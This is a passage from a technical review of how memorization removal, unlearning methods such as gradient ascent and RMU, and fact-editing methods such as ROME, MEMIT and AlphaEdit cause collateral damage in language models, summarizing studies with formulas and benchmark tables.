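Merullo and colleagues also tested the curvature edit on an image classifier that they had trained with 10% random labels. The edit cut recall of the false labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. False labels have nothing useful in common with the rest of the task, so a model can lose them and improve. But quotations and ordinary prose do share something with the rest of language, which may be part of why the language model's perplexity rose.

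#### Later tests of the curvature method

In the closest follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature matrix without the K-FAC approximation. One was an image classifier that had also memorized 500 images of pure noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 directions of highest curvature in its first layer, accuracy on real images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. The same procedure in the last layer did not separate memorization of the noise images from accuracy on real ones.

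In a second classifier, trained with 10% wrong labels, the separation depended on the data used to measure curvature. In one of the late layers, it was clear when the data contained only correctly labeled images, but weaker when wrongly labeled images were included. When all layers were edited together using the mixed data, the separation disappeared. This is a problem for a method whose appeal is that nobody has to know in advance what the model memorized.

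Bernstein and colleagues' mathematical model may explain losses like those in arithmetic. With limited data, a useful but weak feature can become indistinguishable from the directions that hold memorized noise, so cutting the flat directions removes both. They confirm that useful features and memorized noise are separated in some networks and layers, but they did not repeat the OLMo experiment, and they warn against using their results as a recipe for editing larger models.

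In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, choosing heads unnecessary for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of memorized passages the model reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 147.

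This pruning did no apparent damage, but the only ability measured afterward was the one used to choose which heads to prune. Merullo and colleagues would have missed most of the damage from their edit if they had tested only logic and open-book questions. Nobody yet knows whether the pruned GPT-2 XL lost facts or arithmetic.

#### Suppressed or forgotten?

The 2024 warning about varied prompts still applies. Merullo and colleagues tested their edited model in a similar way, and it reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens of a memorized passage before making an error with the original prompts and 13.3 with varied prompts. For Huang and colleagues' two fine-tuning methods, the averages had risen from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. Less memorized text was recovered after the newer edit, although the models and passages were different. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories,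 and they expect that further training could bring some back.

A developer who needs to suppress only a few known passages can make a much smaller change. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed what selected neurons write to the residual stream instead of switching them off, since one neuron can contribute to several features. They made at most five such changes for each of 634 passages in OLMo-7B, restoring the original weights after each passage. When they generated 21 continuations from each prompt in several ways, 24.45% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 32.02% for the closest earlier method. The balance between suppression and side effects varied when they made many edits to the same model, so a long list of passages may need a different approach.

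Ghosal and colleagues propose separating memorization from general ability during training. Their method gives each repeated sequence its own small set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that sequence. Training on other text can't overwrite what these neurons learn, so details specific to the sequence tend to collect there, and the developer can switch the neurons off afterward. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, switching them off left general language prediction as good as after standard training and closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen sequences. The remaining gap suggests that the shared neurons still held some memorized text. The method can't be applied to a model that is already trained, and the developer must know during training which sequences are repeated.

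## Does sharing cause the damage when a subject is unlearned?

A subject such as biology is harder to remove than a list of memorized passages, because it has no exact boundary. Medicine and chemistry use some biology. Developers therefore define the subject by examples. They collect a forget set of text about it and a retain set of text about other things, then fine-tune the model on both.

### How unlearning methods work

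Most methods minimize a sum of two terms, one that rewards forgetting and one that protects everything else. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. With a retain term added, the quantity to minimize is

loss on retain text − λ · loss on forget text

where λ sets how much forgetting is worth. With λ = 0.32, a change that raises the forget loss by 0.4 lowers the total as long as the retain loss rises by less than 0.128. The objective therefore accepts some collateral damage from the start.

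Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), changes activations instead of predictions. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the developer picks a random direction u of length 1 and a number c, then trains the model to minimize

‖h(forget text) − cu‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation there, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Training moves activations on forget text to an arbitrary place where later layers can't use them, and keeps activations on retain text where they were. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that this works when c is larger than the usual length of the activations on forget text. If so, RMU relies on activations outside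 the normal range, which are a source of damage in steering, and is meant to confine them to one subject.

The retain set can leave closely related subjects unprotected. An early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* worked better when the retain text was quite different from the forget text, because the model could relearn the removed knowledge from similar text.

As with steering, a fair comparison needs an equal effect, in this case the same amount of forgetting. Researchers run a method at several settings and plot the rise in retain loss against the rise in forget loss. The best results form a trade-off curve.

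### Six models that differ in how separate biology is

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the forget and retain sets share more structure inside the model. Most tests of this idea changed the data or the unlearning method but kept the model the same, so other differences in the data or method could explain the results. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text, and separated biology from other knowledge to a different degree in each.

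They did this with selective gradient masking, a training method from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a small part of every layer for biology, in these models one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then depends on the article:

- On biology articles, the whole model makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
- On a random 10% of other articles, training sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model has to manage without them.
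- On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and can change every weight.

Shilov and colleagues designed this method so that a developer could delete the reserved weights after training. It works even when some of the text is unlabeled. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Training on the unlabeled text evidently changed mostly the reserved weights, because the model already relied mostly on those weights for Spanish.

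Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved part in place and used masking only to create separation. They trained one model normally throughout and used masking in the others for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps.

To check that this worked, the team averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 test passages and used three standard measures of how far the biology passages were from the others. More masking gave more separation on all three. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to six even steps.

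As a control, the team compared general topics with subjects close to biology (medicine, chemistry and Earth science). Masking treated both groups alike, so the separation between them should have stayed the same. It also grew, but three to four times less. It probably grew because articles on subjects such as medicine contain a lot of unlabeled biology.

These measures compare where passages lie in activation space. A model could use the same components to process two subjects even if their passages lie far apart, so the experiment tests overlap between representations more directly than it tests shared mechanisms.

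### Less damage at equal forgetting

The team applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the results at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. The table compares the most separated models with the ordinarily trained one.

| Method | How it forgets | Damage to general topics | Damage to related subjects |
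|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, mostly where the model is confident | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| RMU | Sends activations on biology toward random directions | About 4 times less | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularization | Moves all weights away from their original values while training on retain text | 1.3 times less (error ranges overlap) | Slightly less (error ranges overlap) |

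If the results are taken at face value, separation prevented about three quarters of the damage to general topics under two methods and about a quarter under the third. The third method's loss uses no biology text. It pushes every weight away from its starting value, and only a small fraction of the weights are reserved, which may be why separation helped less.

The result for gradient ascent is the most convincing, because the models fell into the same two groups on the trade-off curve as they did on the separation measures. The fourfold difference under RMU matters less in practice, because RMU did so little damage to general topics in any model. The model with 20% masking was an exception, since it did about as well under RMU as the most separated models although its biology was much less separate.

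#### What else the training changed

The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so they can't explain the differences. But masking may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It was also designed to localize biology knowledge, meaning to concentrate it in a few weights, which could leave an unlearning method fewer weights to change. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of localization from that of entanglement.

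Masking also trained the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. If unlearning mostly damages those weights, this training should help the model perform better afterward, even if its activations were no more separate than before. Under either explanation, the retained knowledge would depend less on the parts that unlearning changes, so the broad idea that sharing causes damage would still hold, but the narrower claim that overlapping activations cause it would not hold if the training explains the result.

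*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives some support to the narrower claim. It pushed apart a model's representations of the text to be forgotten and the text to be kept, without an objective to forget. A standard unlearning method then worked better on that model. This experiment didn't depend on a reserved set of weights. However, moving the representations of the text to be forgotten may itself have begun the unlearning.

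#### Would large models behave the same way?

The models in the main experiment are about a thirtieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B and were trained only on Wikipedia. A larger model might keep subjects further apart because it has more dimensions, or it might learn more connections between subjects. Wybitul and colleagues measured damage by loss, so the fourfold difference in damage might not mean a fourfold difference in wrong answers.

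There is better evidence that the training method itself works at larger sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) used a related method on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, deleting a module removed its subject about as well as leaving that subject out of training. But the modules had been separate all along, and deleting such a module is much easier than unlearning a subject from an ordinarily trained model. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison by Wybitul and colleagues at that scale.

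### Damage concentrates near the forget set

In these experiments, subjects close to biology suffered more than general topics, partly because the unlearning methods never trained on those subjects. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) shows that unlearning individual examples can also harm other examples close to them. The paper compares each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data, so a loss that also appears in the retrained model doesn't count as collateral damage.

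Their simplest case is linear regression, where the model predicts a number by taking the dot product of an example x with its weights. Suppose the developer deletes one example, x_f, by gradient ascent. Every step adds a multiple of x_f to the weights. After all the steps, the weights have moved by some amount k along x_f, and the prediction for another example x_q has changed by

k(x_q · x_f)

The extra squared error on x_q, compared with retraining, is approximately proportional to (x_q · x_f)². If all examples have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.9 has about nine times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.3. An example at right angles to x_f has almost none. The algebra is the same as for steering, with the deleted example as the steering direction.

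The linear case also shows why gradient ascent can diverge. The error on the deleted example grows by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 1.1, the error is about 117 times as large after 50 steps, and k grows with it.

#### How averages hide it

Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in image classifiers, which are not linear. In one experiment, they applied unlearning to half of the couch images used to train a classifier with 100 classes. Influence unlearning, one of the methods in the table, estimates how the weights would differ if those images had never been in the training data. Local Teacher Distillation is Dolgova and Stich's own repair method.

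| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 99.9% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent made the model fail on a third of the couches it was supposed to keep. The first column barely shows this damage because couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained images, so failing on a third of them lowers the overall average by less than 0.2 points. Influence unlearning has an even better average, but it still makes the model fail on a quarter of the retained couches.

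#### The same pattern in language models

Damage also fades with distance in language models, but doesn't disappear. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, spread over ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. With gradient ascent and no retain term on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz based on the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, respectively. The small difference between the last two accuracy drops suggests much of the harm outside the forget set was general.

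An unlearned model can also fail to answer a harmless question because of what comes before it in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, tested a model after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge. It scored 56.4% on MMLU, but when a question from the removed subject came before each exam question, it scored only 29.4%, little better than guessing. In one example, the model correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but replied "This is a saaaa" when a preface that mentioned biosecurity was added.

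Ling and colleagues blame the damage on RMU's random target, because RMU also sends harmless questions near the removed subject there. Their alternative pulls each activation on forget text toward the nearest activations on retain text. With this method, MMLU fell from 56.6% to 43.0% when the extra question was added. Distraction by an unrelated question may explain some of the remaining loss, but both methods were tested with that question, so it can't explain the 13.6-point difference between them. The choice of method evidently matters as well as the amount of sharing.

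### Protecting the neighbors

Local Teacher Distillation also changes the labels used for the deleted images. Many methods for image classifiers train the model on random labels. But a model retrained without half of the couch images still recognizes 47.4% of the deleted ones, because it has seen other couches, and random labels conflict with what the model learns from the remaining ones. Dolgova and Stich instead train a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then use its predictions as the labels.

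The model then recognized 53.4% of the deleted couches, close to the result of retraining. When the small network learned from randomly chosen images instead, the model recognized only 20.0%, which is too much forgetting by that standard. Accuracy on the retained couches was about the same either way (97.4% and 97.6%). Choosing neighbors therefore mainly improved the model's predictions for deleted and new couches.

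#### Choosing which weights to change

A developer can also limit unlearning to weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, estimate a weight's importance to a set of images by multiplying the weight by its gradient and ignoring the sign. They then score each weight by

max(importance to forget set − importance to retain set, 0)

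They use these scores to select neurons containing about 30% of the model's weights, reset those weights to random values, and retrain only those weights on the retain set. The earlier method they compare against selects neurons only by their importance to the forget set.

In a ten-class image classifier, the earlier method left accuracy on new images 2.58 points below that of a model retrained from scratch. Taking the retain set into account reduced this gap to 0.64 points. On the retained images most similar to the deleted ones, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.04 points.

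The improvement for similar images amounts to about a dozen images out of 4,575. The earlier method's damage wasn't concentrated on similar images, since its gap over all retained images was larger, at 0.49 points. The team had deleted random images from every class and then trained on the retained ones, so there was less reason for damage to concentrate in one group of similar images. The way the score was calculated also mattered. Six versions that gave more weight to the forget set had gaps of 0.28 to 0.44 points on similar images, so most were no better than the earlier method. Dividing one importance by the other protected the retained images but left too little forgotten.

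#### Forgetting first, repairing second

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, split the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and all the rest. Their method has two stages:

1. Raise the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the unrelated examples constant. Leave the related examples out, because protecting them would conflict with forgetting.
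2. Train on the related examples, but remove from each step any part that would change the other two losses.

In the second stage, Cheng and colleagues penalize changes in the whole distribution of losses on the forgotten images, as well as in the average. The average alone can stay the same while the model relearns some images. Suppose two forgotten images each have a loss of 5. If one falls to 0.1 and the other rises to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model recognizes the first image again. Without the penalty on the distribution, the model recovered about 19% of the forgotten training images.

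The method was tested on a classifier that sorts images into broad categories. The classifier was made to forget aquarium fish while keeping four other kinds of fish. The sharing here is extreme because the correct answer for all five kinds is "fish".

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
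| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two stages | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE, an earlier method, seems to have taught the model to stop answering "fish" altogether. With the two-stage method, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on other fish but lost about four points on everything else. So the model can sometimes learn to distinguish tasks even when they share an answer.

The repair was less complete on text. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on wrong labels so it accepted toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to undo this. The share of new toxic sentences it accepted fell from 78.1% to 14.3%, but its accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people also fell, from 95.5% to 85.9%. An existing method called GDR did nearly as well, with 19.8% and 83.9%.

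#### Finding the neighbors in advance

The two-stage method requires the developer to know which retained examples are at risk. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use closeness to the forget set to choose which retained examples to train a language model on more often. Their full method, which also targets the words that carry a fact, improved forgetting and kept retention about as good as with earlier methods.

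Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage before unlearning from features of the forget text and the text at risk, such as how similar the two are in meaning and vocabulary. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, their best predictor explained 82% of the variance in relative damage when they left out each of nine topics in turn. On a tenth, held-out topic, the best result was 71%. Cosine similarity was far worse at predicting the side effects of steering, although the two tasks are quite different. A developer would still have to unlearn some other topics from the same model first, because the predictor is trained on measured damage.

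## What does editing a fact do to the rest of the model?

Unlike unlearning, which removes a whole subject, model editing replaces a single answer. A developer might use it to teach a model the name of a company's new chief executive without retraining. Even if the model learns the name, the edit may cause collateral damage, such as wrong answers about other companies or worse performance on unrelated tasks like arithmetic. The model may also keep beliefs that the new fact contradicts, but that is a different kind of failure, because the edit has changed too little.

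### A matrix that stores facts

Many editing methods build on ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats part of an MLP block as a lookup table. The block's first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream into a vector k, the key (unrelated to the keys in attention heads). The block's last matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the stream. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key represents the Space Needle, and the value carries facts about it, including that it is in Seattle.

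To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Average the key over several texts that end in "Space Needle". Call the result k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change the edit needs to make, and let C be the covariance matrix of the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text (again without subtracting the mean). The new matrix is

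W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Multiplying the added part by any other key k gives the off-target effect:

change in output for k = r · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for k\* itself, and every other key receives some fraction of the same change r. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0), and k = (0.6, 0.8), then k receives 0.6r. If k belongs to another Seattle landmark, that landmark receives 60% of the change that relocated the Space Needle to Paris.

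C steers the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose the mean square of the keys is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the developer edits a fact whose key is (0.6, 0.8). A bystander at (1, 0) would get 60% of the change without C, but gets only about 10% with it, because the edited key lies partly along the less-used second axis. If the edited key is (1, 0), it lies entirely along the first axis, so C doesn't help and a bystander at (0.6, 0.8) still gets 60%.

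### Why a single edit looks safe

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. To test specificity, they then prompted the edited model for the native language of neighbors such as Montesquieu, who also spoke French. The model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

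After a single edit, the share of neighbor questions that GPT-2 XL passed fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. In the larger GPT-J, an edit lowered the share from 83.0% to 78.9%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered it to 10.3%.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made the test harder in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* by stating the edited fact first: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the share of neighbor questions passed. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading changes over several layers so that it can insert many facts at once.

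| Method | GPT-2 XL, usual test | GPT-2 XL, edit stated first | GPT-J, usual test | GPT-J, edit stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 82% | 40% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 79% | 54% |

The extra sentence also misleads the unedited models, so it accounts for part of each drop. But ROME's gap from the unedited GPT-2 XL grew from 2 points to 38. The researchers also measured how far the edited and unedited models' next-token predictions differed on the same prompts, using KL divergence. Stating the edit first multiplied the divergence by about 22 for ROME in GPT-2 XL, but by only 1.3 for constrained fine-tuning. However, edits made by constrained fine-tuning often fail when the question is reworded.

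This damage may occur because the edited matrix writes the new value whenever the text mentions Darrieux, and later attention heads carry that value over to the next question. This explanation is more plausible than overlap between keys, because Montesquieu's name is the same in both tests. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". In one example, they edited a smaller GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome, and mentioning the Louvre then led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome.

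### How the damage accumulates

When many edits change the same matrix, a bystander key receives a share of each change. Suppose every share is 2% and all the changes are equally large. One edit would probably go unnoticed. After 100 edits, the total is about 20% of a full change if the changes point in unrelated directions, and 200% if they all point the same way. ROME also computes C only once, so it doesn't protect the facts that earlier edits inserted.

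Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured how the changes to GPT-2 XL's weights grow with repeated edits. One ROME edit changed 10% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 17% of their original size. After 15 edits, 52% of the entries had changed that much, and the matrix had moved about seven times as far as after one edit. Fifteen unrelated changes of equal size would have moved it about four times as far, so the edits either partly reinforced one another or grew larger.

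The team also tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with 7 billion weights each, using eight tasks that included math, summarization and sentiment analysis. Performance fluctuated but generally declined as edits accumulated. KN, which changes neurons linked to a fact, had the worst results. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task.

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy called RECT, which keeps the 40% of each update's entries that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This preserved over 94% of editing performance and reduced the harm on most tasks. They left open whether it would work for larger numbers of edits.

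Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, counted how many edits a model could take. They inserted CounterFact statements into Llama-2-7B and tested it along the way:

| Edits so far | ROME: MMLU | ROME: GSM8K | MEMIT: MMLU | MEMIT: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 45.9% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 45.8% | 14.4% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 45.7% | 15.1% |
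| 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 9.9% |
| 500 | – | – | 0% | 0% |

A model that scores near zero on MMLU does far worse than guessing, so it no longer produces usable answers. After 10,000 edits with any of three methods, models returned only empty text or random characters.

After 100 edits with MEMIT, scores on GSM8K (written math) had fallen by almost a third, while scores on MMLU (multiple choice) had fallen by only 3%. These results suggest that editing harms some abilities more than others, although Li and colleagues conclude that it harms all of them about equally. Steering also harmed written math more than multiple-choice answers.

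The number of edits a model can take depends heavily on the method and the model. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, left Llama-2-7B's MMLU score at 45.7% after 1,000 edits, but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20. These figures don't show whether the models retained the edits, so they can't be used to compare methods at equal editing success.

Repeated editing can make a model collapse suddenly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, made in 20 rounds of 100. General ability and editing success were stable at first, then fell rapidly after the tenth round, so a test after 500 edits would have given little warning. The directions in which the edited matrix acts most strongly degraded over the same period, although this doesn't prove that their degradation caused the collapse.

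### Projecting edits away from stored facts

ROME and MEMIT try to keep the damage to other facts small. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to make it zero. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and look for directions at right angles to all of them, which form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an update Δ that reads along those directions. Since PK₀ = 0,

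(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the edited matrix returns the old value for every protected key, however large the update is.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) free. An update along it can still change the answer for (1, 0), but it must be 25% larger to have the full effect. The larger update can do more harm to keys outside the protected set. Protecting another key in a different direction would leave no direction free for an edit.

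In real models, the 100,000 keys usually cover every direction at least slightly, so no direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions that the keys hardly use as free, which makes the guarantee approximate.

They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, when reworded | Neighbor questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
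| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each test compares two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT had therefore erased nearly all the knowledge that the neighbor questions measure. AlphaEdit did much better, but the model's pass rate was still 22 percentage points lower than before editing. In this experiment, AlphaEdit protected general ability better than neighboring facts, keeping the original performance on six general tests, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits.

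#### Is it the projection that helps?

Later results cast doubt on how much the projection contributes to AlphaEdit's success. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that with the default settings on Llama 3 8B, the projection matrix P is almost the identity matrix and removes only a few dozen directions from the update. Switching the projection off made little difference to edit success or specificity. A separate term that penalizes large updates mattered much more, and performance collapsed when this penalty was very weak.

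Strengthening the projection to protect more directions improved specificity but made the edits much less effective, because some of the removed directions were needed to insert the new facts. The two-dimensional example shows the same conflict.

Their method drops the projection and penalizes changes to each weight according to its importance, estimated from the squared gradient of the loss on 1,000 MMLU questions. On Llama 3 8B, nearly all edits succeeded with both this method and AlphaEdit, and specificity was 75.7%, a small gain over AlphaEdit's 73.3%. The method may also do hidden damage, because it mostly changes weights with low measured importance. When the curvature edit removed low-curvature directions from the weights, performance on arithmetic and rarer facts fell.

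### Does the protection last?

AlphaEdit's original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) extended the tests to 10,000 edits, made one at a time. They measured how far the outputs for the protected keys drifted and found that the small errors from the approximate null space add up. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, these outputs often drifted further under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT.

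The table gives the share of edited CounterFact questions for which the new answer was the model's top choice, which is a stricter standard than ranking the new answer above the old one. All three methods also used the keys of past edits to avoid overwriting those edits.

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
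| Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit outlasted MEMIT in GPT-J but failed before it in Llama 3, so AlphaEdit's projection is not reliably better than MEMIT's older penalty on changes to stored facts. BetaEdit combines the two. It restores the penalty to limit the leak and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to protect the facts inserted so far. Without either safeguard, Llama 3 had collapsed by 5,000 edits. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projection as edits accumulate and reports that this keeps editing stable for up to 10,000 edits.

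BetaEdit's results also show why damage to facts and damage to general ability need separate tests. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 still scored 57.4 on MMLU, compared with 10.0 for the versions that had collapsed. But the share of neighbor questions it answered correctly had fallen by about half, from 21.8% to 10.2%, which a developer looking only at MMLU would have missed.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results at 2,000 edits, then continued editing in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, several abilities declined after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

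Some of their other numbers are harder to trust. GPT-J's edit success dropped to 48.3% at 5,000 edits and returned to 97.8% at 10,000, which they couldn't explain. Liu and colleagues got 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits on a stricter measure, so the dip may come from the test setup rather than the editing.

#### Outside the benchmark

The standard tests compare the probabilities of short answers, but users read whole paragraphs. When Suresh and Hariharan let edited models write freely, the text was often incoherent, even where the probability scores matched those in the original paper. They found a fault in the code that generated the text, but correcting it fixed only the unedited models' output. They couldn't determine whether the remaining problem came from another fault in the code or from real damage caused by editing.

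AlphaEdit also worked unevenly on newer models. In Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of 2,000 edits worked, and the share of neighbor questions passed fell by only four percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, only 45.3% of the edits worked, yet that share fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption that the effect of changing the matrix reaches the stream unscaled.

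Benchmark edits are also unusually easy to keep apart, because each one concerns a different subject. A company correcting its own records might need to change the chief executive, address and share price of the same firm. These edits would use nearly the same key, so each could overwrite the others. Liu and colleagues tested a similar problem by taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead of from the subject. This token is often a common word such as "is", so the keys overlap heavily. After 300 edits to Llama 3, at most 54.7% worked, and by 2,000 edits the model had collapsed.

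By late 2026, some models can take thousands of edits without losing much general ability, as long as the facts concern different subjects and the method also protects earlier edits. The edits can still damage neighboring facts.

### Facts that should have changed

If an edit makes a model place the Louvre in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and no longer say that visitors to Paris can see it. Researchers call these consequences the ripple effects of an edit. If the model still places the Louvre in France, the edit is incomplete, but it has not damaged an unrelated fact.

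Meng and colleagues found that a ROME edit may not carry over when the sentence is reversed. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The off-target formula suggests that this happens because the reversed sentence mentions Seattle first, and Seattle's key may overlap little with the Space Needle's. The edit then has little effect on the reversed sentence, for the same reason that it has little effect on unrelated facts.

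Reducing overlap between keys therefore can't solve both problems. It protects facts that should stay the same, but it also protects outdated facts that follow from the old answer, because keys reflect how the model represents subjects, which need not match the logical relations between facts. Specificity tests also have to separate these two kinds of facts. A test that counted every changed answer as damage would penalize a model for correctly moving the Louvre to Italy. CounterFact mostly avoids this because its neighbor questions ask about other subjects, but that also means they can't show whether the model applies the new fact's implications.

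## Is it better to act where information enters than where the answer is produced?

In the toy network, zeroing detector A stopped the loop but left quotation intact, while zeroing the shared mechanism M stopped both. There is a similar choice of where to act on factual recall in real models, because recall seems to happen in two stages.

When a model processes the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", MLP blocks in fairly early layers add information about James, including his sport, to the residual stream at the last token of his name. This is the lookup stage. In the extraction stage, attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt, and later components turn it into the prediction "basketball". The model also uses this extraction stage for other athletes, and probably for many other facts.

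Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared edits to the lookup and extraction stages in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They expected changing lookup to remove a fact at its source, and changing extraction to block only one way of expressing it.

### Finding the two stages

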